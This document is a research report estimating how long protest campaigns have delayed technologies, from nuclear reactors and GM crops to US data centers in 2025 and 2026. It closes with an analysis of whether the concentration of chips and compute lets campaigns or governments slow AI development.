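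| Reactors, Sweden | Protests, referendum | 26 months on average | 0 to 1 year | Unclear, possibly none | Yes, in 2010 |
| Reactors, France | Protests | 16 months on average | 0 to 1 year | Unclear, possibly none | No national ban |
| Concorde, New York | Pressure on the airport agency | 18 months | 9 to 18 months | None | Yes, in 1977 |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, Massachusetts | City council vote | 7 months | Up to 7 months | None | Yes, in 1977 |
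| Harvard balloon experiment, Sweden | Open letter, pressure on the launch company | Never flew | No estimate | Little or none | No |
| Nuclear power, Austria | Referendum | At least 47 years | At least 47 years | None | No |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Referendums | 36 years | Up to 36 years | None | Partly; cabinet approved a bill in 2025 |
| GM maize, most of the EU | Supermarkets, crop destruction, government votes | 28 years | Up to 28 years | None | Partly; approvals resumed in 2004 |
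| GM maize, United States | Pressure from European buyers | 4 years | Up to 4 years | None | No ban |
| GM canola, Australia | State moratoriums | 4 years (16 in South Australia) | 2 to 4 years | None | Yes, from 2008 to 2020 |
| GM eggplant, India | Hearings, appeal to a minister | At least 15 years | 8 to 15 years | 2 to 4 years | No |
| Golden Rice, Philippines | Pressure for strict regulation | 19 years | 2 to 8 years | 2 to 8 years | Approved in 2021, halted again in 2024 |
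| Embryonic stem cells, United States | Lobbying for a funding limit | 7.5-year limit | Up to 3 years | Up to 2 years | Yes, in 2009 |
| Shearing frames, Yorkshire | Machine breaking | Months at some mills | About zero for the region | None | No restriction won |
| Threshing machines, southern England | Riots, arson | Up to 20 years | 5 to 15 years in the worst-hit parishes | None | Yes, around 1850 |
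| Port automation, eastern United States | Strikes, union contracts | Up to 12 years | Up to 12 years | None | No; contract runs to 2030 |
| Supersonic airliner, United States | Votes in Congress | 55 years | Up to 55 years | Little or none | No |
| GM wheat, worldwide | Refusal by foreign buyers | At least 16 years | Up to 16 years | Up to 16 years | Yes, in Argentina |
| Blinding lasers, worldwide | Treaty, pressure on the Pentagon | 31 years | Up to 31 years | Up to 31 years | No |
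| Autonomous weapons, worldwide | Treaty talks | None measurable | None measurable | None measurable | No restriction won |

The table measures reactor delays against the builders' own schedules. It leaves out restrictions that scientists or regulators would probably have adopted even without a campaign, and bans on technologies already in wide use, such as landmines.

One country's decision can delay a technology's first use anywhere in the world. Without its moratorium, India would probably have been the first country to grow genetically modified eggplant, about four years before Bangladesh did.

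### Estimates for projects, countries and the frontier

A simple way to combine these cases is to take the median of the midpoints of their ranges. The project estimate uses nine midpoints: the four groups of reactors, Concorde in New York, the Cambridge moratorium, the Chilean reviews, and the American developers' figures for solar and wind. The national estimate uses 12 cases, including Austrian nuclear power and the American supersonic airliner, though three cover only part of a country. The frontier estimate uses every case in the table except the reactors.

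| | Project delay | National delay | Frontier delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Median | 11 months | 8 years | 0 |
| Range of the middle half | 6 to 14 months | 3 to 15 years | 0 to 1 year |
| Median without the two longest delays | 8 months | 5.5 years | 0 |
| Median if campaigns caused half as much | 5.5 months | 4 years | 0 |

The project estimate is the most reliable, because sources as different as Chilean records and American developers give similar figures. It applies only to projects that go ahead.

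The national estimate depends much more on a few choices. For European GM crops, the table uses the time that most farmers have gone without them. Using only the expected two- to three-year delay in approvals would reduce the national median from 8 years to 5.5. The average is even less stable, falling from 12 years to 7 without the Austrian reactor and the American airliner. Some delays are still growing, as in Austria and India.

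The bias toward famous campaigns is a bigger problem. If, for every two national campaigns in the table, researchers overlooked one that caused no delay, the median would fall from 8 years to 2.5. If they overlooked one for each campaign in the table, it would fall to zero. The samples of energy projects suggest that such omissions are common, since most communities don't mobilize and most contested projects go ahead. Eight years is therefore a reasonable estimate for a campaign that has already won a national restriction, but much too high for one that is just beginning.

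Frontier delays are rare even among famous campaigns. Only five of the 18 cases have one, and the median of those five is five years. The two longest are among the least certain, because even without the campaigns, Monsanto might have dropped its wheat for commercial reasons and armies might have bought few blinding lasers. For a typical campaign against a technology that several countries can develop, the best estimate of the frontier delay is zero.

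### Conditions behind long delays

Six conditions could plausibly make a delay longer:

- **Visible site:** opponents can gather at, or attack, a particular place where the technology is in use or under test.
- **Veto point:** opponents have at least one, counting binding contracts as well as official decisions.
- **Weak economics or a substitute:** buyers can do without the technology at little extra cost.
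- **Triggering accident:** a disaster or scare alarms the public before the decision.
- **Few producers:** only a handful of organizations can supply the technology.
- **Low rivalry:** governments don't expect to fall behind another country if they hold back.

The table shows how the national and worldwide cases score on these conditions, ordered by the midpoint of the estimated delay. For the three worldwide cases, the estimate is of the frontier delay.

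| Case | Delay (years) | Visible site | Veto point | Weak economics or substitute | Accident | Few producers | Low rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, Austria | 47 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supersonic airliner, United States | 27.5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear power, Italy | 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | 15.5 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
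| GM maize, most of the EU | 14 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| GM eggplant, India | 11.5 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threshing machines | 10 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GM wheat | 8 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Port automation | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Golden Rice | 5 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| GM canola, Australia | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
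| GM maize, United States | 2 | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Embryonic stem cells | 1.5 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Shearing frames | 0 | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Weak economics and few producers are the two conditions that best distinguish the ten delays of five years or more from the five shorter ones. Eight cases clearly meet both conditions, and seven of them had long delays. The exception is Australian canola, where most states lifted their bans after the EU approved the imports, which removed the commercial reason for the bans. The three cases that meet neither condition had short delays or none.

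When few organizations can supply a technology, opponents have only a few decisions to change, and if the technology is not very valuable, the people making those decisions lose little by giving way. Pan Am and TWA didn't want Concorde badly enough to keep their options to buy it, while Yorkshire mill owners had good reason to keep buying shearing frames.

However, weak economics also makes it harder to attribute a delay to the campaign, so six of the ten long delays have ranges that start at zero. If campaigns caused a quarter of those delays instead of half, port automation and GM wheat would move into the short group.

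Veto points also matter, since opponents had a veto point in eight of the ten long cases and only two of the five short ones. But a veto blocks only the activity it covers. The limit on stem cell funding applied to federal grants, so private donors could still fund the research, whereas the Austrian referendum left the reactor's owners with no other way to open it.

Visible sites were also more common among the long delays, but four of the ten had none. A visible site may help people organize more than it helps them win. For example, larger wind farms draw more opposition, and Stokes and colleagues found less opposition to American projects that the community partly owned and profited from.

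Accidents were less important than the history of nuclear power suggests. Italy is the only case of a long delay with a clear accident, and the scares that helped European campaigners against GM food were unrelated to it. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) gives accidents more weight, citing the Fukushima meltdown and the discovery of the ozone hole. But Harrison mostly chose well-known protests that may have succeeded, and accidents help make protests well known. An accident can strengthen a campaign that already has a veto point, as Three Mile Island did on Long Island.

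Low rivalry is common in both groups, so by itself it doesn't guarantee a long delay. GM crops had little geopolitical importance, and *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's study of the protests in Europe, notes that governments there could restrict the crops without an international treaty. Strong rivalry didn't always prevent a long delay either, since countries could give up supersonic airliners and blinding lasers without losing much.

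These patterns are too weak to support a statistical model. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, but there are only 15 cases, and six of them belong to the same dispute over GM food. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten examples of the rarer outcome for each condition, which would mean about 60 short delays here, but there are only five. The scores also depend on judgments made with knowledge of the outcome, so a technology may be called weak because it failed. Rescoring one short delay on a condition changes the share of short delays that meet it by 20 percentage points.

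## Opposition to data centers in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Residents in nearly every American state are fighting new data centers. These fights are the best current evidence of how much a campaign can slow AI, because analysts can follow each site from its first permit to its opening. By the fall of 2026, opponents had stopped many proposals but had delayed only a small part of the capacity due to open in 2027. The capacity due in 2028 is less certain to open on time, because governors have begun to freeze permits statewide.

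### Who the opponents are and what they want

In early 2026, 833 groups in 49 states were fighting data centers, about twice as many as at the end of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). The opposition has spread beyond the neighbors of planned sites to statewide and national advocacy groups, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it. President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing," but experts told PolitiFact in September that this was exaggerated.

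Most complaints are local. Residents fear that they will pay for new power plants and transmission lines through their electricity bills, and that cooling systems will use up scarce water. They also object to noise, fumes from gas generators and the loss of land. Many resent the tax breaks that developers receive and the nondisclosure agreements that stop local officials from discussing a project.

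None of these complaints is about what AI models can do, so a developer can often address them by spending money or improving the design. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) lists several options, such as paying for grid upgrades, changing the cooling design or negotiating an agreement with the community. Amazon's cloud business has stopped using nondisclosure agreements for its data centers. A campaign against AI itself would be harder to satisfy in these ways, but it might also attract fewer people.

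The opposition is popular in both parties. In an exit poll of the November 2026 midterms, 76 percent of voters nationwide opposed a new data center in their community (Kearney and Crooks 2026, *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*). In an October poll, 79 percent of likely Texas voters supported limiting how many data centers companies can build in the state.

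### How local opponents stop a project

A large data center usually needs zoning approval, building permits, environmental permits and a connection to the electricity grid. Being refused any of these can stop the project, and the zoning vote often comes first, when the developer has spent the least. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) summarizes a count by a group called Relae, which found that community pushback stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five, which are the hardest to attribute to opponents because a developer without a customer might have withdrawn anyway.

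Opponents also go to court. In Prince William County, Virginia, homeowners sued over the rezoning for a huge data center complex next to a Civil War battlefield. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not properly advertised the public hearing. Compass, one of the two developers, has since withdrawn.

More than 300 local governments have adopted moratoriums, usually to give themselves time to write new rules. Some votes were close. In Memphis, Tennessee, an 18-month pause failed when the city council split 6 to 6, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its moratorium to June 2027 without a dissenting vote.

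Many of these moratoriums delay nothing at first because no one has proposed a data center in the places they cover. Boise, Idaho, had no applications for "mega data centers" when it paused them in November. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new data centers through 2031 although no specific one had been proposed, and Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year pause after Google proposed a data center in a neighboring city in Minnesota, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026). Such bans may still discourage developers from applying.

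A few moratoriums cover places that matter more to the industry. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and its board voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline that appears in DCD's article *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. A pause on new applications mostly affects buildings that would open several years later.

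By November 4, 2026, Americans had voted on 47 local ballot measures about data centers, and the side that wanted tighter controls had won 46 of them, according to Greenwood, citing the election website Ballotpedia. In some cases voters approved new restrictions, and in others they rejected proposals that would have encouraged development. People are more likely to call a vote where opposition is already strong, so these places are not a random sample.

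### Why the counts disagree

The main counts of how much local opposition has held up data centers appear to conflict. Data Center Watch found that opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025. For the second quarter, it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, measured capacity instead. In September it estimated that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 GW inside areas with local restrictions faced delay. In October it raised the estimate to 2.3 of about 21 GW, with all the delayed capacity at three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

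| Counted by | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Projects blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Projects stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2026 | Capacity delayed by local restrictions | 1.5 of about 20 GW |
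| SemiAnalysis | October 2026 | Capacity delayed by local restrictions | 2.3 of about 21 GW |

All of these figures could be right. Suppose a county has three projects. A newcomer has announced a $20 billion, 2 GW campus but has no customer or source of power, and the county refuses to rezone the land. An established company has its permits and is halfway through building a $3 billion, 0.3 GW data center. A third company plans to open a $2 billion, 0.2 GW data center next year, but a moratorium delays its building permit by six months.

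| Method | Result for the county |
|---|---|
| Projects blocked or delayed | 2 projects, $22 billion |
| Projects stopped | 1 project, $20 billion |
| Capacity due next year that faces delay | 0.2 of 0.5 GW |

The newcomer's campus accounts for most of both dollar figures, although it might never have opened. Real proposals are often just as speculative. In April 2026, companies were asking to connect more than 410 GW of large new loads to the main Texas grid, mostly for data centers. The state's demand for electricity has never exceeded about 85 GW. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros classify 311 GW of the requests as phantom demand in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026). They argue that nearly all the proposals opponents have defeated had no equipment on order and no agreement to connect to the grid.

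Dollar figures are also hard to convert into capacity. One project in San Marcos, Texas, is planned to provide 1.2 GW and cost more than $10 billion, or at least $8 billion per gigawatt. Including the chips, a gigawatt can cost around $50 billion. The $130 billion in the first quarter could therefore represent from less than 3 GW to about 16 GW, depending on what developers included in their announcements.

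The SemiAnalysis estimate is low because a moratorium delays a data center only if the project is inside the area it covers, still needs the kind of approval that officials have paused, and needs that approval before the pause ends. Most of the capacity inside restricted areas did not meet all three conditions. For example, four Indiana counties that adopted moratoriums had no data centers, and SemiAnalysis was tracking no projects there beyond the earliest stage of planning.

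Commercial interests could bias the counts in either direction. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security company, and sells detailed reports on the political risks to data centers. Its reports are more valuable if developers and investors think those risks are large. SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to big technology companies and Wall Street investors, and has publicly staked its reputation on predicting rapid construction. But it also sells early warnings of delays, so it would lose customers if it ignored delays. McLaren's summary does not mention whether Relae has a stake in the result.

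SemiAnalysis measures near-term delay better, because it checks local filings and satellite images for each site. But outsiders can't check most of its data, and its estimate of delayed capacity rose by half in about a month. Data Center Watch is more useful as an early sign of where companies will struggle to build later in the decade.

Even the higher SemiAnalysis estimate implies a short average delay. The firm expects 38 GW to open in 2027. If all 2.3 GW of the delayed capacity had been due that year, and each project lost 11 months (the median for the contested projects in the previous section), the average delay across all 38 GW would be about three weeks. This calculation leaves out the state permit freeze in Texas, which SemiAnalysis excluded from its October estimate.

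### From county boards to governors

State governments can delay more projects than a county can, and in 2026 they began trying to do so. Legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of the year, and members of both parties proposed statewide moratoriums in 14 states. In April the governor of Maine vetoed what would have been the first statewide ban, though Maine had less than 0.005 GW of planned capacity. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then introduced the country's first statewide moratorium, a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind.

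Texas matters much more, because companies plan to build about a quarter of the country's new AI infrastructure there (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had supported the industry months earlier, stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid. He also ordered an audit of their power use, water use and tax breaks. Rural opposition helped push Abbott to act, but so did the large number of requests to connect, which would have worried the grid's operators even without a campaign.

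A developer without a grid connection could still try to generate electricity on site, usually by burning gas, but gas generators need air permits. On September 21, Abbott blocked this option too by telling the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to pause environmental permits for data centers.

The commission did not fully enforce the pause. In October two watchdog groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that it was still approving some construction permits. The commission then suspended those permits and shut down its online filing system so that staff could review paper applications by hand. Some other reviews, including air emissions certifications, appeared to continue as before, according to *TCEQ suspends stormwater approvals, other data center-related reviews appear unchanged* (Larned, 2026).

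Oregon had already stopped data centers from using state land. On October 9 it froze their air and water-discharge permits until July 1, 2027.

### The November vote and the Texas freeze

On November 3 Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state legislator who had promised an immediate moratorium on data centers. Hinojosa won 56 percent of the vote, according to Radcliffe's (2026) election-night report, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*. She will be the first Democratic governor of Texas in more than 30 years.

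Opposition to data centers probably helped Hinojosa, but nobody has shown that it decided the race. Martin and Baddour (2026), in *Democrats’ Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform*, attribute the result partly to public anger over the construction boom. But Democrats also did well elsewhere. Calvin Jillson, a political scientist in Dallas, told Radcliffe that Abbott had done nothing in particular wrong "except to be a visible member of Team Red." In September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

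Ten days after the vote, Abbott's office told the environmental commission that grid officials had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities. The commission then resumed its normal reviews (*Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, The Gilmer Mirror, 2026, reprinted from The Texas Tribune). The permit freeze had lasted just under eight weeks. The separate pause on grid connections was supposed to last until the end of the audit, and the grid operator, ERCOT, plans to report its findings on December 10.

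The end of the permit freeze may be temporary. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027 and wants to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes laws that protect household electricity bills, end tax incentives for data centers and give communities a say. The regular session runs from January 12 to May 31. Developers have reason to get their permits before Hinojosa takes office, so the promise of a moratorium may speed up some projects even if it later delays others.

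In late November the Alabama Reflector reported that several leading House Democrats were calling for a national moratorium on new data centers.

### Why 2028 is more exposed than 2027

A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so most of the buildings due in 2027 had their permits before the freezes began. SemiAnalysis expected 33.8 GW to open in 2027 in the 20 states with the most planned capacity, and roughly three-quarters of it was already under construction by November 2026. Satellite images showed more than 24 GW in an advanced stage of construction at just 40 campuses (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, *Datacenters 2027*, 2026). Most of those campuses were more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already in place.

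Stopping these projects would also be expensive. By mid-October, companies had signed just under $1 trillion in data center leases in 2026 that they could not cancel. (The article's subtitle puts the figure at $1.3 trillion.)

SemiAnalysis expects the United States to add 62.2 GW of data center capacity in 2028, but builders had not started on most of it by November 2026. Barkin and colleagues examined the 13 states with the largest planned additions before that month's election, leaving out Virginia and Mississippi, which had no state elections then. Ten of the 13 were electing a governor. Nine of the 20 major-party nominees for governor wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted stricter conditions. Each position had about as many Democratic as Republican supporters among the nominees.

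If the candidates who wanted a pause had won everywhere, their states would have contained roughly 30 GW of the data center capacity due in 2028. Whatever the results, 5.7 GW would have been in states whose winners wanted a pause, mostly in Ohio and Oregon, where both nominees favored one. Hinojosa's victory in Texas, which accounts for about 18 GW, or close to 30 percent of the national total, raised that minimum to 24 GW. This is nearly two-fifths of the capacity SemiAnalysis expects the country to add that year.

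Exposed capacity is not the same as delayed capacity. If openings in Texas are spread evenly over the year, a freeze of *m* months would push at most about *m*/12 of the state's 2028 capacity into 2029:

| Freeze on Texas permits | Length | Capacity pushed from 2028 to 2029 | Share of national additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott's, September to November 2026 | About 2 months | At most 3 GW | 5% |
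| A new one, from January to the end of the session | About 4.5 months | At most 7 GW | 11% |
| A new one, from January until new laws take effect in late summer | About 7.5 months | At most 11 GW | 18% |

These limits assume that every Texas project loses the full length of the freeze. Many would lose less, because they already have their permits or slack in their schedules. But a backlog of applications could keep projects waiting after a freeze ends, and the table does not include the pause on grid connections.

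The research firm BloombergNEF had estimated in August that the effect could be much larger, with Abbott's audit delaying 49.8 GW of data center load and costing projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The 49.8 GW is almost three times the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects Texas to add in 2028, so the estimate must cover several years of construction or projects that SemiAnalysis doesn't expect to open that soon.

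A governor's party may matter less than whether the governor demands conditions or a pause in permitting. Developers can meet conditions by spending more, but they can't get permits during a pause, however much they spend.

### Delays from power, equipment and finance

Many data centers are delayed for reasons unrelated to opposition. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that up to half of that year's capacity could be delayed. Similar claims had circulated since April, when Bloomberg cited figures from Sightline Climate, a market research firm. Sightline estimated that only about 5 of the 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction, and Bloomberg attributed the delays to a shortage of electrical equipment, much of which comes from China. Even if that estimate were correct, it would be weak evidence of how much the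 campaign had delayed data centers.

Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that two large technology companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over the previous six months, Knuhtsen's group had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1 percent for data centers that the largest companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that developers rent out.

Some data centers were delayed for ordinary reasons. A New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius was supposed to have 100 megawatts running by the end of 2025, but had only about 25 in mid-December. Suppliers had delivered equipment late, and installing it took much longer than putting up the building. Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, fell behind because of bad weather, permit problems and the redesign of the Nvidia systems it was going to house.

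The effect of opposition is harder to separate from other causes of delay at Project Jupiter, a campus that the developer STACK is building for Oracle in southern New Mexico. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would deliver capacity to customers in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis now expects no power there until 2029. The site was supposed to run on two sets of gas turbines. The applicant hoped to avoid the stricter rules for major polluters by keeping each set just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but regulators calculated that one set could emit up to 521 tons.

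In March 2026 the regulators postponed their decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing. They cited both about 7,155 public comments and the applicant's own plan to change the application. Oracle switched from the turbines to fuel cells in April, which pollute less but still need gas. The state land office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross public land, and federal regulators objected that the pipeline company lacked approval from the state's historic preservation office. The federal regulators began a full review in May.

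Opponents clearly contributed to the three-month postponement. But without the pipeline, the campus would have opened late even if nobody had commented on the turbines, so avoiding the postponement would not have saved three months. Environmental groups also intervened in the pipeline case, and Knuhtsen and colleagues believe local opposition slowed every step. They conclude that opponents rarely kill a well-funded project of this size but can add months to its permits. Opponents could therefore have caused anywhere from almost none to most of the delay at Project Jupiter, depending on whether officials would have blocked the pipeline's route without their opposition.

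Finance became a bigger concern in the fall of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, and also about whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

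The campaign may therefore have made borrowing slightly harder for developers. Tighter financing could also end projects whose cancellation opponents will later count as a victory. The fall in share prices threatens data centers due in 2028 more than those due in 2027, which mostly have tenants and are already under construction.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that shortages of memory and processor chips may limit growth in 2027 and 2028 more than shortages of buildings or electricity. If so, some data centers delayed for months by a permit freeze would have stood partly empty for those months anyway, and the freeze would cost their owners money without delaying much computing.

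## Whether concentrated computing power gives campaigns a lever on AI

Training the most capable AI models takes chips that only a few companies can make and very large data centers. That should make frontier AI easier to slow than most software. But local opponents can target only the data centers, and developers can often put the chips somewhere else. Even a campaign that permanently removed a tenth of the world's AI compute would set back the growth of that compute by only about six weeks. Governments could slow AI much more, because they can restrict the chips themselves.

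### From chip-making machines to AI models

The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan, which makes chips that other companies design, owns the most important factories for AI chips. Chips designed by Nvidia provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and those designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes as stacks of memory beside the processor that feed it data.

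Most of the finished chips go to a few technology companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

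The table shows how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide, the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
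|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.5 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.7 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 4% |

The five developers' combined share was therefore about 38 percent. It could have been as high as half, because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold that year were already running. The remaining compute served smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose which posts and ads people see.

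Compute is even more concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72 percent of it has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

### Why AI might be easier to slow than other software

A programmer can write most software on a laptop and copy it for almost nothing, which is one reason the American restrictions on encryption failed. A frontier AI developer needs hundreds of thousands of chips, housed where there is enough electricity to run them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, points out that governments can track and control compute in ways they can't with data, and describes ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as a chokepoint.

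The buildings are also hard to hide. Epoch AI has used satellite images and permits to locate 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). The largest sites are becoming more conspicuous, because the record power capacity of a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

This argument applies better to new frontier models than to existing ones. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, people can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. Even for new models, the argument holds only if opponents can reach the chokepoints, developers can't easily move, and less compute slows progress.

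### Who can reach the chips

American residents can ask a county board to refuse a data center, but county boards have no power over ASML or TSMC. If a data center is blocked, the owner of the chips meant for it can install them elsewhere. Developers that rent data centers can also switch to another provider. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire Memphis data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents of compute, from its rival xAI.

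A national government can restrict chips wherever the data centers are. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and to what it needs to make its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

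Smugglers evade even these controls. They brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China still trails the United States despite the smuggling. A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data center, in Tennessee.

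Governments can also regulate the models by requiring safety tests or prohibiting particular uses, which a zoning board cannot do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries where developers are based have the strongest claim to set such rules, but that countries hosting the data centers also have a claim. A campaign that wants to affect chips or models therefore has to persuade a national government, which for most of the world's AI compute is the US government.

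### Moving to a friendlier place

Developers already move projects within the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that large companies hold land in several places at once, and when a vote looks likely to go against them, they often withdraw and build in a friendlier county. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call this practice jurisdictional arbitrage. They warn that it is under threat because legislators have proposed restrictions even in states that used to welcome data centers, such as Virginia and Georgia.

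A financial model of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries was used to study what would make developers leave the United States. A one-year delay would cost an American data center about $543 million, or more than 5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, about $441 million. The United States ranks second to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) by the value of the data center, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. The model relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, so the ranking is rough.

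However, moving abroad is a slow way to avoid a short delay. Getting from approval to the first running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, not counting the time needed to find a site and plan the project. A developer facing a six-month moratorium in Texas would usually do better to wait. Moving abroad makes more sense when a project has not started, or when developers expect American restrictions to last for years.

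The Gulf states could take some of the lost projects, but not all. A gigawatt of data centers running constantly uses almost 9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The longest Texas freeze in the previous section would delay at most 11 GW, which would use about 12 percent of the 800 terawatt-hours the Gulf countries generated in 2023. All 62 GW due in the United States in 2028 would use about two-thirds of that electricity. Data centers in the Gulf are also at risk of attack. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. In the model, a long war would drop the UAE to sixth place.

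Other countries have their own bottlenecks. New data centers can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. China has plenty of electricity and a government that can override local opposition, but it lacks the chips. The American government could also prevent relocation by blocking chip exports, which no state or county can do.

### Converting lost compute into lost time

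If compute grows at a steady rate, a loss of capacity is equivalent to going back to an earlier date. Let *g* be the continuous growth rate per year and *s* the share of compute that a campaign removes. Compute at time *t* is then (1 − *s*) times what it would have been, and it reaches any given level later by:

delay = −ln(1 − s) / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If compute triples every year, *g* is ln 3, or about 1.10. Losing half the compute then causes a delay of 0.69 / 1.10 = 0.63 years, or 7.6 months.

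Tripling each year is slightly too fast for current conditions. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total computing power of all chips in use did triple in 2025, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

| Effect of the campaign | Delay if compute triples yearly | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold yearly |
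|---|---|---|
| Removes 10% of compute | 1.2 months | 1.4 months |
| Removes 25% | 3.1 months | 3.8 months |
| Removes 50% | 7.6 months | 9.1 months |
| Slows growth to a doubling each year | 15 months for each tenfold increase | 10 months for each tenfold increase |

A one-time loss causes a longer delay when growth is slower, because the industry takes longer to replace it. In the last row, the delay keeps growing. A tenfold increase takes 30 months at 2.5-fold annual growth and 40 months if growth slows to a doubling each year, so the industry falls another ten months behind with every tenfold increase.

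The formula assumes that compute stays below its old path by the same percentage forever. If a campaign instead removes a fixed number of chips and later construction continues as planned, the delay shrinks over time. After a year of 2.5-fold growth, a 10 percent loss becomes 4 percent, and the delay falls from 1.4 months to about two weeks.

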